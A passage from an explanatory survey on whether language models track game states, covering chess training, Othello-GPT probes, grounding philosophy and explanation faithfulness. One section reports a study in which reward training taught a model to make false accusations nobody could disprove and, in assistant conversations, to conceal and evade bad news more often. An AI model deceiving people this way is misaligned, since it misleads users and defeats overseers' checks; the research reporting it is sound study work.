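| No chess training | 61.5% | 56.6% |
| Commentary only | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Best moves and board tasks, then commentary | 23.2% | 27.9% |

The last row uses the same board format in both stages. When the format changed between stages, the benefit was much smaller or disappeared. The extra stage also included 100,000 best-move examples, so the board tasks may account for only part of the improvement.

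Misreadings of the board became much less frequent after commentary training, with or without the extra stage. But when the extra stage used diagrams, illegal sequences of moves were more frequent than in the original model. Kim, Sheng and colleagues point out that the commentaries also contained longer continuations, which gave more opportunities for error. The model still lost track of the board over long lines, though it may not have become worse at tracking each move. The board tasks involve one move at a time, so they give little practice at tracking long lines.

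Learning a skill separately also doesn't ensure that a model will use it in a larger task. Qwen3-8B predicted the exact next position 61.3% of the time when it read and wrote FEN. When it was trained to convert the FEN into a diagram, make the move and convert the result back, in sequence, it was right 91.2% of the time. A version that learned these three steps as separate tasks got fewer than 1% of positions right when it had to combine them.

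### Accusations that nobody can refute

Training can also lead a model to replace statements that others can disprove with ones they can't. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three games with secret roles, including one in which two werewolves hide among four villagers. They first fine-tuned the model on turns from games that stronger models had won, then trained it with a reward that depended mainly on whether its side won. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 57% to 81%.

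Another language model labeled the speeches of players with something to hide. The share that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%, while the share that accused a player the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. Such an accusation is also false, but the other players cannot disprove it from the public record. A checker that sees only that record could not disprove it either, so using the checker as a reward could encourage this kind of lie.

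The change carried over to non-game conversations in which an assistant had an incentive to hide bad news. With longer training, outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, but concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. He and colleagues found no significant change in the share of truthful responses, although a measure that counted only false claims would have shown an improvement.

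### Does the explanation account for the move?

In Parfenova's September 2026 test, described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B could rarely guess GPT-4.1-mini's move once the explanation no longer named it. Qwen3-32B did no better. It correctly guessed 0.7% of the moves from the position alone, 2.0% with the edited explanation, and 73.7% when the explanation still named the move.

These rates are low partly because the guessers often failed to return a readable move. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38% to 40% of its own moves from the edited text. But it may have chosen the same moves again without relying on the text, and Parfenova ran the position-only comparison with only the other two models.

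Some true explanations are too general to identify a move. In the four-piece position, "this makes the rook more active" could describe several moves, whereas "this wins an undefended pawn" identifies the capture on a5, because the board has only one pawn. Removing mentions of moves and squares from an explanation can also remove a real reason, so a wrong guess doesn't prove the explanation was unfaithful.

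Irrelevant text in the prompt can influence a model's choice of move. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank all the legal moves in 50 puzzles. The model placed the correct move in its top three in 42% of the puzzles, but that share fell to 26% when the prompt included a short explanation from a different puzzle.

A reader can rely on a true explanation for facts about the board, but the model may have chosen the move first and then found true facts to support it. The consistency reward in process supervision doesn't rule this out, because a model can assign the highest win rate to a move it has already chosen.

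A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the move changes. Kshirsagar did this with the internal vectors that a model used in place of written reasoning. Replacing them with a single fixed vector, which contained no information about the board, did not significantly change how often the model moved legally, so the legality of its moves did not depend on the vectors' content.

A researcher could edit the model's written reasoning from "nothing defends the pawn on a5" to "a bishop defends the pawn on a5" and let the model continue. If the model no longer takes the pawn, its choice depended on the sentence. If it still takes the pawn, the original sentence may have played no part in the choice, or the model may have rechecked the board and detected no bishop.

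## What the errors show about grounding

A model can write that a bishop defends a pawn when the board has no bishop, even though its words depend in part on the board. It can also make a long run of legal moves without tracking where the pieces are.

"Grounding" has two meanings. In the practical sense, a model is grounded if its statements depend on the state of the environment. Philosophers use the word for the more basic question of how a word or symbol comes to be about anything.

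### How words come to be about things

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates the philosophical question with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who knows no language and has only this dictionary could look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on forever without learning what any of them means. Harnad argues that a program that manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position. People can interpret its output, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

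He proposes connecting basic words to the senses. A system would learn which visual features distinguish horses from other things, attach the word "horse" to those features, and then use words it had already connected to define new ones.

Harnad also distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. A thermostat turns on the furnace below 70 degrees, but no part of it contains that rule. Likewise, a high rate of legal moves shows that a model behaves in accordance with the rules of chess, but not how it does so.

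Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply Harnad's problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they hold that these intentions are about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation, however many it sees.

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can keep up with small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can only send the kind of praise that has followed similar messages, and when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot help. Bender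 and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

Another of Bender and Koller's examples is closer to a rule-governed environment. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run. They argue that it could not work out a program's output, because the text of programs does not contain that information. They concede that real collections of code include unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. A learner that could interpret these tests would have what they call partial grounding.

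This concession limits how far the argument applies today, because Bender and Koller direct it only at systems trained purely on form, and developers now also train models on checkers' verdicts and human ratings. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing what a speaker means with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. So even on their view, the falsity or acceptability of a sentence alone doesn't show whether the system that produced it grasps meaning. The octopus, for example, produces many acceptable sentences without understanding them.

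Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that some language models do have states that are about the world. The two philosophers distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links between words and sensory experience, links among words, and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. They consider *referential grounding* the basic one. It is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents, and it has two main conditions:

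1. The internal state must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes, and the system must use that information.
2. The system must have acquired the function of representing the thing, through learning or natural selection.

Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

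For a language model, the chain of causes runs through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people know about enriched uranium, only from what they have heard or read. The function can come from training that rewards truthful answers. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict a game's moves may be enough, because the most efficient way to predict them is to learn the rules.

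If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, an error is not evidence against grounding. A representation can be wrong about the world, unlike smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. They add that a system can have the function of representing something and still perform it badly, as prey animals do when they keep reacting to predators that are not there. By this standard, the Qwen model that Kim, Wang and colleagues rewarded for describing captures correctly is a better candidate for grounding than the version rewarded only for its moves, even though it still got many captures wrong.

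One objection is that a chess piece in a text game is only a word related to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that pieces and positions belong to a small world whose rules are not rules of language. The answer seems stronger for software, where a command can delete an actual file. But they do not think acting on the world is enough for grounding. They argue that having a robot carry out a language model's plans does nothing to ground the model unless the model was trained on whether the plans succeeded.

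Both sides of this dispute expect some errors and disagree about what they mean, so counting errors will not settle it. The practical question is easier to investigate, and researchers have done so by examining the internal workings of small networks.

### Reading a board out of a network

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. A list of moves gives only the squares where players placed discs, so finding a disc's current color requires working through every later move that might have flipped it.

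In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. They never gave it a board or the rules. Its preferred next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. They also trained a version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

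To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used a *probe*:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white.
3. They tested the classifier on examples it had not seen.
4. They did the same with an untrained network for comparison, because even random processing preserves some information about the moves.

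At the best layer, a probe with a hidden layer of its own got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, always got more than 20% wrong.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the Othello network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the label for a black disc changes every turn. Linear probes trained to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

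A probe can show that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story about someone who calls out Othello moves from out of sight and turns out to have arranged two kinds of seeds to match the current board. Someone testing whether the caller relies on the seeds would have to move one and see whether the next call changes.

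Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They adjusted the activations until the probe output a different color for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
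|---|---|---|
| One disc changed, possible board (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changed, board that no legal game can reach (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changed by adding a vector (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased by adding a vector (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the strongest evidence because no game in the training data could have led to them, so the network cannot have memorized which moves come next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise treats the edits as confirmation that the internal board has a causal role in choosing moves.

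However, the network does not always need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. A shortcut may be enough at that stage because a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it seems to use both methods. A network can therefore represent the board correctly and still produce some of its output without using that representation.

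Other researchers extended the results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. Adam Karvonen obtained similar results in 2024 with a network trained on lists of chess moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

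Most of this work is several years old, and all of it concerns networks trained specifically on game moves. It shows that a network can form a usable internal board by learning to predict the next move. The experiments do not address whether a large general model has such a board while it writes chess commentary.

### Valid turns on an incoherent map

A network can also choose valid moves almost every time with a much poorer record of the state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a model as having recovered a world if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the continuations the rules allow. They prove that a model that predicts the next step perfectly would meet this standard, but a model that predicts it nearly perfectly can still fall far short.

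Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without checking the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore use two measures that look further ahead. They are easiest to see in a smaller game with two columns, left (L) and right (R), that hold three discs each:

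- **Compression** tests whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. The move lists LR and RL both put one disc in each column, so the model should allow the same continuations after either.
- **Distinction** tests whether the model separates different states. After a first move of L, the left column has room for only two more discs, so the continuation LLL is impossible. After a first move of R, it is possible. The model should allow LLL only in the second case.

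The next move alone would not reveal the difference, because both columns are open after either first move. Both measures are necessary. A program that picks columns at random passes every compression test but fails every distinction test, and a model that relies on move order can fail compression even if it separates different states well.

The researchers then trained networks on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The table's distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that each network got right.

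| Training routes | Next turn valid | Location found by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. To test whether a network with a good map could produce this through occasional errors, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

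The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other valid ones. With random detours at 10% of turns, only 8% of the routes from the first network and 3% from the second were still valid. By contrast, 97% of the random-walk network's routes were valid even when half the turns were detours. The training data for the first two networks contained few wrong turns, if any, and so few examples of recovering from one.

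The random-walk network's compression score of 50% shows that its map is not fully consistent, but not that half of the map is wrong. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and the network failed a pair if it gave any turn in those continuations less than a 1% chance after the other history. If each continuation had 25 turns, the network would have 750 chances to fail each pair, and about one inconsistent turn in 1,000 would be enough to fail half the pairs.

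Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 98% on compression, while the one Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0%. With random detours at 10% of moves, the random-game model still produced legal games 97% of the time, but the championship model did so only 5% of the time. Yet Li and colleagues' probe had read more than 90% of squares correctly in the championship model, so a model can behave inconsistently even when a probe can read most of the board from it.

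Varied training data may explain the contrast, but there were also well over 100 times as many random games. Move order can also reveal something about the players, which can help a network predict expert moves. So not all of that network's compression failures are evidence that it lacks a representation of the board.

The same gap appeared in general language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of the researchers' seating puzzles when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 21% on compression. It often accepted a new clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements possible. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40%, although their results include 53% for Qwen 1.5 110B.

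### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

If a model has learned the rules of chess, it should follow them as well on an unfamiliar board as on a familiar one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with three kinds of positions, 500 of each. Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Shuffled positions come from ten random moves by each side and do not occur in the database. For the scattered positions, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

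Each model received the FEN code and had to recommend a move, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The table gives the share of illegal moves.

| Model | Familiar | Shuffled | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this increase their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalize, because the rules are the same in every position. The increase is good evidence that success in well-known openings depends partly on familiarity, but weaker evidence that the models have not learned the rules.

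Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were failures of notation. Pleiss and colleagues counted any reply without a properly written move as illegal, which applied to 14.4% of Claude's replies but under 0.5% of Gemini's. Notation therefore does not explain the overall pattern, which also held when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation.

Scattered positions are probably also harder. Placing pieces on random squares should produce more checks and more pieces that cannot move without exposing their king, so more of the natural-looking moves are illegal. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the three groups differ in material and tactics.

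A model may also misread the board. The FEN code of a scattered position is itself an unusual string, and the researchers did not try another way of presenting the position. If a model misreads a bishop on d4 as being on c4, it can apply the rules correctly and still propose an illegal move.

Reasoning helped in all three groups. Pleiss and colleagues measured the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, counting an illegal move as 1,000. With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5's loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in scattered ones. The difference between the two kinds of position shrank from about 795 to 287, but the ratio grew from 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues emphasize the growing ratio and infer that reasoning mostly amplifies memorization, a conclusion that depends on comparing ratios rather than differences.

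Newer models may do much better. GPT-5.5 with reasoning made almost no errors on *HalluWorld*'s chess questions, whose positions also came from random legal moves. Those positions most resemble the shuffled group, though, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle scattered pieces.

### Lookahead that does not affect the move

Even when a model's written reasoning describes the game correctly, its move may depend on only part of that reasoning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using four-in-a-row, a game in which players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to convert each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered.

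The researchers then tried to predict each model's move from its tree in two main ways. One method scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backward, assuming that both players choose their best options. The other scored only the position right after each candidate move and ignored the rest of the tree. The second method predicted every model's moves better. When only one method was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

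The first method may have done worse because its scoring formula, which Chen and colleagues adapted from research on human players, judges distant positions badly. But they report that the result did not depend on the formula's details. They also deleted selected paragraphs from the reasoning, much like the edit suggested at the end of the previous section, and again found that the moves depended mainly on the shallow part.

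A model's written statement about a position three moves ahead may not have influenced its move, whether the statement is true or false. Error counts in written reasoning are therefore direct evidence about the text, but only indirect evidence about how the model chose the move.

### Finding the cause of a false sentence

A model can have the right information and still write a false sentence, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed diagonal moves in *battlebrushes* even though it could list the legal moves perfectly.

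A language model can write true sentences just by repeating what is common in its training data. "White has a king" is true in every chess game, and "White's king is on e1" is a good guess early in the game. Even the version of CICERO's language model that was never given the state of the Diplomacy board wrote messages consistent with it more than half the time.

To find out what lies behind a particular error, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. Take the false claim "My rook can go to a8" in the four-piece position, where a black pawn on a5 is in the way. Each possible cause predicts a different set of results:

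| Cause | Answer to "What stands on a5?" | White knight added on a8 | Diagram replaces the FEN | Tool lists the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the pawn in the FEN | "Nothing" | Drops the claim | Probably drops the claim | Drops the claim |
| It sees the pawn but lets the rook pass over it | "A black pawn" | Drops the claim | Keeps the claim | Keeps the claim |
| It writes a common rook move whatever the board shows | Either | Keeps the claim | Keeps the claim | Keeps the claim |

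The added knight separates the last two causes because a rook cannot land on a piece of its own color, even if the model wrongly lets it jump over other pieces. In practice the causes can occur together, so a researcher would need to test many positions.

Changes to the state work best when both versions look ordinary. If the altered board is as strange as Pleiss and colleagues' scattered positions, a model may fail because the board is unfamiliar. Moving the pawn from a5 to b5 avoids this problem and makes the claim about a8 true. The researcher can then ask about both boards and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the individual questions right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

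Presenting the state in a different format tests whether the model has trouble reading it, as GPT-4o-mini did with *HalluWorld*'s maps. The test is fair only if neither format includes anything the model would otherwise have to work out.

Tools that supply the game state directly made GPT-5.4's chess commentary much more accurate. They returned piece locations, legal moves and engine evaluations together, so the improvement could have come from any of these. Adding them one at a time would show whether the model had lacked information about the board, the rules or the consequences of a move.

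For models whose activations are accessible, a probe could locate the error more precisely. Suppose a model writes "Black's bishop defends the pawn" about a board without a bishop, and a well-tested probe can read the model's internal board. If the probe finds a bishop there, the internal board was wrong and the sentence described it accurately. Removing the bishop from the activations should then remove it from the sentence. If the probe finds no bishop, the internal board was correct and the error arose when the model turned it into words.
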